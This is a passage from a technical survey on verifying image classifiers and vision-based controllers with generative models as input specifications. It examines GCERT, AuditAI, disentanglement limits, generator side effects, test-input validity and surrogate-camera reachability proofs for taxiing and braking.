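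GCERT's soundness lemma states that the whole certification is sound exactly when both the verifier and the segment are sound. A sound segment misses no image that the change can produce. A complete one contains no others, and the lemma treats completeness in the same way. To show that the segment is sound, Yuan and colleagues rely on a continuity condition,

$$\tfrac1C\, d(z,z') \;\le\; d(G(z),G(z')) \;\le\; C\, d(z,z').$$

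They argue that the segment cannot miss an altered image, because two different codes would then have to produce the same image, which the left-hand inequality forbids. This does not follow, because a cross-fade from an upright digit to a rotated one satisfies both inequalities when $d$ measures pixel differences, yet it contains no digit at half the angle. Training also only encourages the condition, without guaranteeing it. Yuan and colleagues estimated $C$ on 10,000 inputs and got values from 2 to 5, depending on the dataset.

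A successful run of GCERT therefore proves the property for every image on the segment. The claim that these images include every rotation up to, say, 30° is empirical. Yuan and colleagues support it by sampling images between two versions of a digit and checking that the rotation, shift, scaling or shear never exceeded the difference between those versions. Every check passed, which is good evidence that the segment stays within the intended range, but some values within that range could still be missing.

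With that caveat, GCERT combined with ExactLine gave exact answers for 100 handwritten digits in less than four seconds each. A classifier with three fully connected layers kept its answer up to an average rotation of 41.1°. A six-layer convolutional classifier kept its answer up to 72.3°, and the same design reached 90.0° after training on rotated, shifted and scaled digits. For a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, turning the face left the decision unchanged on at least 97.6% of the segment. Changing the eyes, including adding glasses, left it unchanged on between 60.3% and 69.7%.

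Yuan and colleagues also compared GCERT with DeepG, a tool that starts from the mathematical formula for rotation. GCERT's bounds on each pixel were about 40% narrower. The difference may come partly from greater precision and partly from the generator missing some rotated images, since DeepG covers all of them by construction.

For weather, the generator takes a photograph and a number for the strength of the rain or fog. It learns from separate collections of photographs, such as sunny and rainy ones, which need not show the same places. On 500 dashcam images, a verifier proved that the steering decision stayed the same for 97.5% under light rain and 70.9% under heavy rain, and for 96.2% under light fog and 61.7% under heavy fog. In some of the unproved cases the decision really changed, and in others the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove that it stayed the same. The generator produces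 only one image of a photograph at each strength, so even proving every case would cover only one way for each photograph to become rainy.

### A range for a few entries of the code

Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, avoid verifying the generator at all. In their system, AuditAI, the classifier and the generator share an encoder $e$ that turns an image into a code. The rest of the classifier, $f_d$, works from the code alone. For a change that corresponds to the entries $z_i$, such as the angle of a face, the property is

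$$\|z_i - e(x)_i\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f_d(z) = \text{correct class},$$

with all other entries fixed. The verifier only has to follow the five fully connected layers of $f_d$, so AuditAI can use large generators of faces, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs (a standard collection with 1,000 classes). The designers also train the classifier to make the proof succeed.

The drawback is that the proof covers only codes. Applying it to images requires assuming that the encoder gives a photograph of a turned head the same code as the original except in the entries for angle, which the proof does not establish. Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran a related test by changing the brightness of real images directly. Of 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified at radius 0.5, they counted 96 as open to attack in pixel space. They describe this as "only 9.6%", but that seems high for certified images.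 The true number may be lower, since they judged vulnerability with a bounding method that can fail to prove a safe image safe.

For chest X-rays, they also checked whether the generator still produced the intended kind of image as the radius grew. The table shows the share of test images for which verification of a pneumonia classifier produced no proof, and the share of generated pneumonia images that an existing detector recognised.

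| Radius | Test images without a proof | Generated images recognised as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 81% |
| 2.0 | 43% | 75% |

People asked to tell generated X-rays from real ones did little better than chance at radii up to 1.0, but were right more than 70% of the time at radii of 4.0 or more. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recommend leaving such large radii out of the system's specification sheet.

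Users are supposed to encode each new image and check that the relevant entry of its code falls within the range on that sheet. But the range comes from averages over the training images, while the proofs concern neighbourhoods of individual codes. A new image can therefore pass the check even if its code lies outside every neighbourhood a verifier has covered.

### Diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and use a large network to remove it over many steps. They produce far more varied images than the generators above. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a diffusion model to search for failures in image classifiers and object detectors, but does not prove that none exist. For each test, the method adjusts a small auxiliary network until the diffusion model produces an image that makes the tested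 system fail in the desired way. It found 20 to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generative methods in a similar amount of time.

A proof would be much harder because the verifier would have to follow the denoising network through every step, and even the small vision transformers in the 2025 competition were difficult to verify. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the generator, so it could in principle use a diffusion model, but each certificate would require thousands of generated images. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, found only one framework for verifying the robustness of such models. That framework gave probabilistic guarantees, and it verified the diffusion model itself instead of using it to generate inputs for another network.

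A generative model that makes better pictures does not necessarily define a better input set. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in preliminary attempts, diffusion-based editors often added visible artefacts or changed the object's identity. Specialised GANs often produced unrealistic images of objects outside their training domain.

### What the sets leave out

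A latent radius has no natural unit. Replacing a generator $G(z)$ with $G(z/2)$ produces exactly the same images but doubles every radius. AuditAI's reference radius is 2.0 for X-rays and 0.02 for ImageNet, which does not show that the X-rays vary a hundred times as much. Dividing by $\sigma(x)$ does not solve the problem, because the scale then differs between images and between generators, as Wu and colleagues note. A radius becomes meaningful only when someone ties it to something outside the latent space, such as degrees of rotation, the share of real snowy photographs whose codes fall inside it, or the point where people start to notice that images are fake.

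The shape of the region also affects test results. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared two ways of restricting a GAN's codes when testing classifiers. Mixing codes under a guided search found more faults than random restriction and produced images that were more varied and more often valid.

Whatever region is chosen, the property can cover only images that the generator can produce. Yuan and colleagues trained generators on synthetic rectangles and found that the generators could reproduce the kinds of change in the training data, including intermediate amounts, but not new kinds of change or larger amounts. A generator trained on images of light and heavy snowfall might therefore produce moderate snowfall, but not snowdrifts.

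Even for a familiar kind of snow, the set usually contains only a near match to a real photograph. The classifier can label the match correctly but still misclassify the photograph, since small pixel differences can flip its answer. The user could also require robustness within a pixel ball around every generated image, with balls large enough to reach the photograph, but then the search would no longer be limited to a short code.

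## Do latent directions match the changes people mean?

Suppose a user finds a direction in latent space along which a generator's street scenes become foggier, and labels it "more fog". A verifier will then treat the images along it as fog, but the label can be wrong in four ways:

- The scene also gets darker, because most of the foggy training photographs come from early mornings. The proof covers fog at dawn and leaves out fog at noon.
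- The correct answer changes. As a "30" sign fades, the generator redraws it as an "80". If the property still demands "30", a correct classifier fails it and a faulty one can pass.
- Some kinds of fog are missing. The generator draws an even haze but never a fog bank that hides half the road.
- The image shows nothing. Far enough along the direction there are only grey smears, which produce useless counterexamples. They do no harm if the proof succeeds anyway.

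### Why images alone cannot separate fog from darkness

A latent code is entangled if changing one entry changes several properties that people would name separately, and disentangled if each entry controls one.

Let $a$ be the amount of fog in a scene and $b$ its darkness. Assume that they vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a generator $G(a,b)$ draws the scene. Now define

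$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that converts $u$ and $v$ back to $a$ and $b$ and then applies $G$ therefore draws the same images with the same probabilities, but raising $u$ adds fog and darkness together. No collection of photographs, however large, can show which generator has the "right" entries.

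Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this in general. Let $z$ be a code with at least two entries that vary independently, so that its density is a product $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $h$, from the set of possible codes onto itself, such that

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ almost everywhere, for all } i, j, \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(z) \text{ has the same distribution as } z.$$

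The condition on the derivatives means that changing any entry of $z$ changes every entry of $h(z)$. Because $z$ and $h(z)$ have the same distribution, a generator that takes $h(z)$ as input can produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that learns only from images cannot distinguish $z$ from $h(z)$, so the entries it learns are entangled with respect to at least one of them. The result also holds for distributions such as the uniform distribution, where the trick with $u$ and $v$ would not work.

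The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, but real photographs might have structure that favours the right entries, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs, using six methods designed for disentanglement, on seven simple image datasets with known true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Scores that need no labels, such as how well the VAE rebuilds its inputs, did not reliably identify the good models. When the disentanglement measure stayed the same, settings chosen on one dataset and used on another did at least as well as a random choice 59% of the time.

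So a user needs some information beyond the images. Labels for the amount of fog help if the photographs include both bright foggy scenes and dark clear ones. If every foggy photograph is also dark, a direction that adds both fog and darkness fits the labels perfectly. Pairs that show the same scene with and without fog are better, because the generator only has to learn the difference. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used pairs in which a program adds fog to a clean photograph. Nothing else differs within each pair, but the fog is only as varied as the program makes it.

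Photographs from several environments can also help. Suppose fog varies more in a second town, so that $a$ has variance 4 while $b$ still has variance 1. The entries $a$ and $b$ are still independent, but $u$ and $v$ have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$. A method that uses each photograph's town label to look for entries that are independent in both towns can rule out $u$ and $v$. Generators that mix the factors in more complicated ways require more environments and further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues suggest related sources of information, such as images grouped by a shared property and the order of frames in a video. With any of these, somebody still has to find out which entry represents fog.

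GCERT's directions are perpendicular, and Yuan and colleagues rely on this to keep different changes separate. This is not enough in general, because the directions for $u$ and $v$ are also perpendicular. Yuan and colleagues' rain and fog generators are trained on separate collections of photographs, so any other difference between the collections, such as the lighting, can become part of the generated "rain".

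### Unrequested changes in current image editors

Much of the recent evidence on such side effects comes from diffusion models that edit images from written instructions. These models are much better generators than the ones a verifier can handle, but they still produce these side effects.

Image editing models can change objects that the instruction didn't target, which Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) call attribute leakage in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*. In their example, the instruction is to turn a yellow bell pepper into a red pumpkin and a red bell pepper into a golden apple, but a green pepper that should stay the same becomes a golden pumpkin. They trace much of the leakage to the text encoder, often CLIP's. The encoder pads each instruction to a fixed length with end markers, and the embeddings of these markers mix the meanings of all the words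 in the instruction.

One benchmark has 3,000 edits of 20 images. When four existing methods made these edits, pixels outside the objects to be edited changed by 18 to 30% of the full brightness range (root mean squared error). The method introduced with the benchmark reduced this to about 4%, partly by copying the background from the original image. Copying the background works for edits to particular objects, such as peppers, but not for adding fog, which should change the whole image.

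Removing a concept from a model has side effects too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests erasure methods on prompts that describe an erased object with some attribute next to an object the model should still draw. Automatic classifiers found the attribute on the wrong object more than half the time for every method.

In the largest of these measurements, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent editors on 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a cleaner or a doctor. No instruction asked for a different skin tone, yet the editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71% of the 5,040 results. The share was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people.

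Two vision-language models did this scoring. People who rated 500 of the images also found differences between racial groups, but the average lightening they reported was only about a third as large as in the models' scores. Their ratings therefore support the direction of the effect but cast doubt on the exact percentages. Seo and colleagues reduced unwanted changes of apparent race in one editor by adding a description of the person's features to the instruction. A user who wants to change only the fog might likewise have to list what must stay the same, but that list can never be complete.

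A test must also measure whether the editor made the requested change, since an editor that does nothing preserves everything. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) scores requested changes and preservation separately. Its method made 97.8% of the requested changes in images generated by the same diffusion model, and mostly left other attributes alone. On existing pictures from another benchmark, it made only 13.6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second test used a setting that keeps the result close to the original. But certification usually starts from a real photograph, where editing is harder.

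### When the image changes class or stops making sense

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people what generated test images show. They ran five programs that alter an image until a classifier gives a different answer. The starting images showed the digit 5 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and pizza for ImageNet. Each program produced 100 images per digit dataset, and the four that supported ImageNet each produced 20 images for it.

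Then 220 people on a crowdsourcing site judged the images. Two people looked at each image, and each of them either named its class or said that it did not belong to the domain. Riccio and Tonella dropped any image if the two disagreed about whether it belonged.

Two of the programs, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, use a generator. Sinvad adds random noise to one entry of the latent code at a time. On house numbers, people recognised a digit in 90% of its images, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. On handwritten digits, every image was valid, and 58% still showed a 5. On ImageNet, the two judges agreed about only ten of Sinvad's 20 images, and they called four of those ten meaningless. Feature Perturbations alters values inside the generator but keeps them within the range seen in training. All 20 of its pizza images still showed pizza, but only 46% of its valid house-number images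 still showed a 5.

The house-number results probably overstate the problem. A program that adds only slight pixel noise kept the label in just 50% of its valid images, though such noise can hardly turn a 5 into another digit. Many of these photographs are hard to read, and some include neighbouring digits.

The percentages also describe images that the program counted as misclassified, not typical images from the generator. If the generator turns a 5 into a 1 and the classifier answers "1", the program counts that as a failure. A verifier selects its counterexamples in the same way, so the study is a reasonable guide to how many of them would be spurious.

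Newer generators do not solve this. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) repeats the exercise with 364 people and includes diffusion models. The table covers the larger of the two step sizes tested. It gives the share of apparent failures in which both people who viewed the image saw a valid image that still showed the intended class.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
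|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas and worst on both kinds of digits. A small change of shape can turn one digit into another, but a slightly altered pizza is still a pizza. Traffic signs are like digits in this way, and speed-limit signs contain digits. The VAE's ImageNet figures are based on only 14 and 25 images.

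A generator can make exactly the change the user wanted and still change the correct answer. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) changes the weather and scenery in images from a driving simulator, then checks whether a car still keeps its lane. The study leaves out snowy weather because a slippery road may require a different steering angle even if its shape is the same. Adding snow doesn't change the correct answer for a program that reads signs, but it may for one that steers.

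### Filters for invalid images

Since people cannot inspect every image, some researchers use another network to remove the invalid ones. The filter of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, is a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier under test. It works as follows:

1. Encode the image and draw a code from the resulting distribution.
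2. Decode the code into a mean and a spread for every pixel.
3. Compute how probable the original image is under these values. Images unlike the training data should get a low probability.
4. Reject the image if the probability is below a threshold.

To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues take a second dataset that is certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and choose the value that best separates the two datasets. On these datasets, the filter's rates of accepting invalid images and of rejecting valid ones were each at most 1.5% for digits and 6.2% for house numbers. The filter rejected an average of 42% of the test images from three programs that alter pixels, including every image from one program.

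Riccio and Tonella compared this filter and a similar one with their human judges and found 78% agreement overall, but agreement varied widely. Dola and colleagues' filter agreed with people on only 10 of 93 images from a program that changes the lighting of handwritten digits or covers parts of them. It rejected 65 digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not. The 42% is therefore probably not a good estimate of how many images a person would reject.

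More important here, the two programs that use generators produced 26 images that people judged invalid, and both filters accepted all of them. A likely reason is that the generators and filters are trained on the same kind of data, so a filter can accept an image made of familiar textures even when the whole makes no sense. The autoencoder that Xie and colleagues put into their specifications may have the same weakness. These filters also don't check whether a valid image still shows the original class.

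A filter can do better if it checks for a specific kind of change. The driving study uses a network to mark the road in the images before and after an edit, and rejects the edit if the two road areas differ too much. People judged 108 pairs of images and reached a consensus on 87. The filter rejected 20 of the 23 edits that they thought had changed the road, but also 16 of the 64 that they considered fine. If a specification included such a filter, a proof would not cover those 16 edits.

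### What generators leave out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects missing from generated scenes. They used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, ran it on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and compared the area each class covers. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, the best of three GANs came much closer to the real statistics than the other two, but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

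To see what happens in a single picture, they took real photographs that contain the missing objects and searched for the closest image the generator could produce. Searching over the codes of a deep generator works badly, so they searched over the input to its later layers instead. Those layers can draw everything the whole generator can and more, so if they cannot draw an object, neither can the generator. The search may miss a good match, so a failure is strong evidence but not proof. The closest images showed the church with nobody in front of it, rather than with badly drawn people.

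GAN training makes such omissions likely. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains that the usual objective penalises implausible images heavily but penalises leaving out part of the data only mildly, and that the discriminator may be too small to detect what is missing. VAEs are trained to reconstruct every training image, which discourages outright omission, but their images may be blurred.

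A generator that leaves out large human figures would seriously undermine a proof of a property such as "brake for pedestrians in fog". The verifier might prove that the car behaves correctly in every generated scene when most of those scenes contain no pedestrians. Bau and colleagues' method could reveal the omission, but only for object classes that the labelling network recognises.

### What a person can see in samples

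Meaningless images are the easiest to catch, because anyone can recognise a grey smear without knowing what the image should show. A person who knows the intended label can also see when the class has changed, unless the image is hard to read or the correct answer depends on something invisible, such as the grip of the road.

After a successful proof, the user has no counterexample image to inspect and has to draw samples instead, which can miss rare errors. If one code in 1,000 turns a "30" into an "80", a batch of 100 samples has about a 10% chance of including such a code.

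Entanglement is harder to notice because each image may look natural on its own. A slightly lighter face or darker street looks suspicious only next to the original. A small shift may be detectable only as an average over hundreds of pairs, and only if someone thinks to measure skin tone or daylight.

Looking at samples doesn't reveal which kinds of fog a generator can't produce. A thousand flawless pictures of haze, for example, don't show whether it can draw a fog bank. To find out, the user has to check how closely the generator can reproduce real photographs of fog banks, which requires knowing that fog banks matter and having photographs of them.

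## Can a learned image generator replace the camera in a proof about a controller?

Unlike a classifier's output, a controller's output affects what the camera sees next. If a car brakes too gently, the obstacle is closer in the next image and the car has less room to correct the mistake. A proof that the car never hits the obstacle therefore has to cover the loop from state to image to action to next state.

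Let $s_t$ be the physical state at step $t$, such as the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The camera $P$ turns the state into an image, the controller $C$ turns the image into an action, and the equations of motion $f$ give the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; C(P(s_t, e_t))\big).$$

Here $e_t$ stands for everything else that affects the image, such as the weather. Engineers can write down $f$, and $C$ is a network with known weights, but $P$ usually has no formula (geometric camera models, covered in the next section, supply one for simple scenes). Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead. Nobody can define that set mathematically, but the set of all images that a given generator can produce for a distance of 5 metres is precisely defined.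 The generator serves as a surrogate camera $g(s,z)$, in which the latent code $z$ replaces $e_t$.

The surrogate followed by the controller is a composed network that goes from states and codes to actions, so a verifier can bound its output. Reachability analysis uses such bounds to work out every state the system could get into. A common version works as follows:

1. Divide the possible states into small rectangular cells.
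2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest action that any state in the cell and any code in the allowed set $Z$ can produce.
3. Use $f$ to compute where these actions could take the system, and record every cell that this region touches.
4. Find the cells from which some chain of recorded moves leads to an unsafe state. All other cells are safe.

If $S_0$ is a set of starting states that passes this check, the proof establishes that

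$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\;\; \forall z_0, z_1, \dots \in Z:\quad s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, C(g(s_t, z_t))\big) \text{ never reaches an unsafe state.}$$

This statement covers only the surrogate loop, which does not include the real camera $P$. How far the real loop strays from the surrogate loop is a separate question, which researchers have mostly answered by measurement.

### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

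*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's state is its sideways distance $p$ from the runway's centreline and its heading error $\theta$. A network estimates both from a wing camera's image, and a rule sets the steering angle to $-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$, where the hats mark the network's estimates.

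The surrogate is a conditional GAN that generates an image from the state and a latent code with two entries. The code is meant to represent what the state leaves out, mainly the position along the runway, which determines, for example, whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues trained the GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it, because the verifiers of the time could not handle the original. The code's entries ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but codes near the ends of that range often produced images with artefacts, so the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8.

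Using 16,384 cells, Katz and colleagues proved two properties of the surrogate loop. First, the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. Second, if it starts on the runway with a heading error of at most 10°, it moves to a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from some cells near the edge where it points outwards, probably because it has no room to turn.

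To check the surrogate, they introduced a recall metric. For each training image $o_i$ with state $s_i$, a verifier searches for the closest image that the generator can draw:

$$d_i = \min_{z \in Z} \|G(z, s_i) - o_i\|_2 .$$

The recall at a distance $r$ is the share of training images with $d_i \le r$. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. The metric clearly separated the chosen generator from another trained directly as a GAN. The GAN left out large parts of the centreline's dashes, while even the chosen generator's worst match only showed the runway's edge at a slightly wrong angle.

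Unlike trial and error, this search cannot miss a good match. But the metric compares the generator only with its own training images, all taken from a 200-metre stretch that starts about 300 metres down the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied the same runway and steering rule with a larger network that reads colour images, using the flight simulator itself instead of a surrogate. About 110 metres along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. At night, when the marking was too dark to see, the aircraft also stayed on the runway there, but it left further along because the centreline was too dark as well.

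This does not contradict the earlier proof, which concerns a different network, but it shows how much can depend on details that a surrogate trained on one stretch of runway would never generate. A perfect recall score would not reveal that these details are missing.

### Analysing several steps together

Cai and colleagues identify two reasons why the taxiing proof is looser than it needs to be. One is that the method bounds the steering angle for a cell, then treats every angle within those bounds as possible at every position in the cell, even though an aircraft further to the right steers further to the left. This loses the connection between position and angle, as in the earlier two-pixel example, and a similar remedy is to analyse the equations of motion together with the two networks.

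The other reason is that the method rounds up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop before an obstacle. The cells are 0.6 metres long and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 1.5 centimetres in a step, but if it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it enters the next cell. The analysis must then assume the car could be anywhere in that cell, including the edge nearest the obstacle, and at any speed in the cell's range. After enough steps, the analysis has moved an almost stationary car through every cell to the obstacle. When the analysis took one step at a time, it could not prove any state safe.

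They join several rounds of the loop into one long network and round up only at the end. With two steps, the slow car stops before the rounding can undo its loss of speed. Two steps proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669. The region where the taxiing aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with a more exact single step and 240 with two. But computing time rose from 51 hours for one step to 3,955 for two.

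The rounding can also make a worse controller easier to verify. When Cai and colleagues let the braking controller act only 5 times a second, simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same for taxiing. The provable share of the states fell from 90% with one action per second to 76% with ten and 0% with a hundred. For a controller that acts continuously, they replaced the network with straight-line approximations plus an error margin and obtained 84%, but this figure is not fully proved because verifiers could not confirm the error margin for about 80% of the cells.

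Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since settled the whole greyscale braking problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Their most productive addition is to work backwards from a collision as well as forwards from the start. The car is safe if, at some intermediate step, none of the states it can reach could still lead to a collision. The table shows the results for the 10,000 cells at 20 actions per second. A failure means at least one simulated run from the cell ends in a collision.

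| Surrogate camera | Analysis | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues, three steps together | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The number of failures is high partly because the grid includes states where a crash is unavoidable, such as a car travelling at 30 metres per second right in front of the obstacle. The strongest possible braking is about 7.9 metres per second squared, so no controller could avoid a collision from roughly 32% of the states. The greyscale result took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, even though the state has only two numbers. In the colour case, nearly all of the undecided cells were ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

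### One image per state

The greyscale proofs cover almost no variation in what the camera sees at a given distance, even though the GAN's code is supposed to represent differences in weather and light. The GAN's training draws each of the code's four entries from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the proofs allow each entry to vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. A random code falls within those limits about four times in a billion.

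The box could be widened instead, but nobody knows by how much, because the code's entries have no physical meaning. A wide box also makes the analysis much looser, since the verifier has to allow for every code in it at every step. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the code. A world model is a network that predicts what a system will observe, and the paper's Deterministic World Model generates exactly one image $g(s)$ for each state $s$.

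The tests covered braking and three standard control exercises: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging a pendulum upright. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the states reachable with a GAN surrogate spread so widely in the hill task that the verifier could not prove the property for any starting cell. The 2026 revision compares robustness intervals, the verifier's bounds on the margin by which a property holds. The property is proved if the whole interval is above zero. With the same starting states and verifier, the deterministic model's intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than the GAN's.

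Part of this gain comes from proving less, because the proof covers one image per state instead of many. For the pole, the hill and the pendulum, this leaves out no real variation, since a program draws each picture from the state alone and the GAN's latent code only adds noise. On a road, the same distance can look very different at noon and at dusk, and the deterministic model omits that difference. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may perform poorly under large changes in lighting.

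Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but give it a physical meaning. In their colour model, the code is a single number, the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. Their proof therefore covers every height of the sun, as the model draws it, even if the height jumps between steps. It does not cover rain or another town, since neither was in the training images.

### Training the camera on the controller

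The images of the Deterministic World Model are not trained only to look right. Its training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{rec}}(I, \hat I) + \lambda\, \big\| C(\hat I) - C(I) \big\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the real image for some state and $\hat I = g(s)$ is the surrogate's. The first term compares pixels and gives more weight to the important parts of the picture. The second compares the actions that the controller under test takes on the two images.

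There is a good argument for the second term, because an image affects the loop only through the action it causes. If $C(g(s))$ equalled $C(P(s))$ in every state, the two loops would behave identically, however strange the surrogate's images looked. The term also doesn't push the controller towards safe behaviour. If the controller brakes too late on a real image, training encourages the surrogate to generate an image on which the controller also brakes too late.

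But a wrong image can satisfy the second term. Suppose an image has two pixels and the controller's braking force is their sum. The real image is $(0.6,\, 0.2)$, with the obstacle on the left, so the force is 0.8. A surrogate that draws $(0.2,\, 0.6)$ puts the obstacle on the wrong side, yet the force is still 0.8 and the second term is zero. A controller that used only the left pixel would brake with a force of 0.6 on the real image and 0.2 on the surrogate's.

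The pixel term normally prevents this, so the outcome depends on $\lambda$. Geng and colleagues report in their revision that weighting the second term heavily makes the surrogate fit the given controller rather than the camera. In the extreme case, the images no longer matter. The surrogate and controller together reproduce the actions recorded in training and fill in the gaps between them, and a proof shows that this fitted curve is safe.

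Even a moderate weight makes the specification less independent. A specification should define the inputs that a network will face, whatever the network does with them. Here the controller $C$ is both the network under test and part of what determines those inputs. This has practical consequences:

- If developers retrain the controller to fix a fault, they also have to retrain the surrogate, and the old and new proofs then concern different sets of images.
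- A close match between actions on the training images is weak evidence that the surrogate resembles the camera, because training aimed for exactly that match.
- At states between the training examples, the match may fail. Networks can react strongly to tiny pixel patterns, and a surrogate trained through one network may come to rely on patterns that affect only that network.

Training the surrogate on the controller also goes against Xie and colleagues' advice to keep the two networks separate. A user could check for harm by measuring the difference in actions on new states for the controller used in training and for another controller. If the difference is much larger for the other controller, the surrogate has fitted the one used in training.

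The second term's benefit seems too small to justify this loss of independence. In the first version, Geng and colleagues estimated how far the surrogate's trajectories stray from the real ones in 95% of cases, with $\lambda$ set to 0.001. Replacing the GAN with a deterministic model trained only on pixels reduced this deviation by 46 to 92%, depending on the task. Adding the second term reduced the remaining deviation by 9 to 24%.

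Akinwande and colleagues trained their model on images alone, which let them use it to compare networks. They combined it with three networks that estimate the distance from the image and ran the analysis for 10 hours on a graphics processor for each one. The analysis proved 120 cells for a convolutional network, 55 for an attention-based network of similar size, and 10 for a much larger attention-based one. The largest network was the hardest to verify but also the most accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the others. The model still has some dependence on the controller, because the training images come from drives in which the braking controller acted on the true distance, and states that the controller rarely visits may be poorly represented.

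### How far apart the two loops are

Geng and colleagues ran the surrogate loop and the real one from the same starting states and compared the trajectories. They differed by 0.07 to 0.8% of the state range on the three simple tasks and by 4.45% on braking. If the distance to the obstacle ranges over 8 metres, 4.45% is about 36 centimetres. A proof that the surrogate car always stops at least 20 centimetres short would then not rule out a collision when the controller sees real images. These figures come from sampled runs, so larger deviations may exist. The first version of the paper turned such measurements into a statistical guarantee about the real loop (a later section examines such guarantees), but the revised version claims a proof only for the surrogate loop.

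Comparing images is easier than comparing trajectories, but less informative. *Structural similarity* is a standard score that equals 1 for identical images. On new frames from a driving simulator, Akinwande and colleagues measured 0.45 for the greyscale GAN and 0.71 for their own greyscale world model, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. For colour images, a GAN scored 0.49 and their world model scored 0.82. They note that the GANs get the average brightness right but lose the structure of the scene. The comparison somewhat favours their own models, since the GANs' training images are unpublished and may have looked different, and only the colour world model received the height of the sun in each frame. Still, the only braking problem that has been completely solved uses the greyscale GAN, which scored lowest of the four.

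A small image error can matter a great deal in one state and not at all in another. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the size of the network's estimation error poorly predicts whether the taxiing aircraft will leave the runway. Average pixel error is even less directly connected to that outcome, so trajectories are a better measure, especially from states where the proof has little margin.

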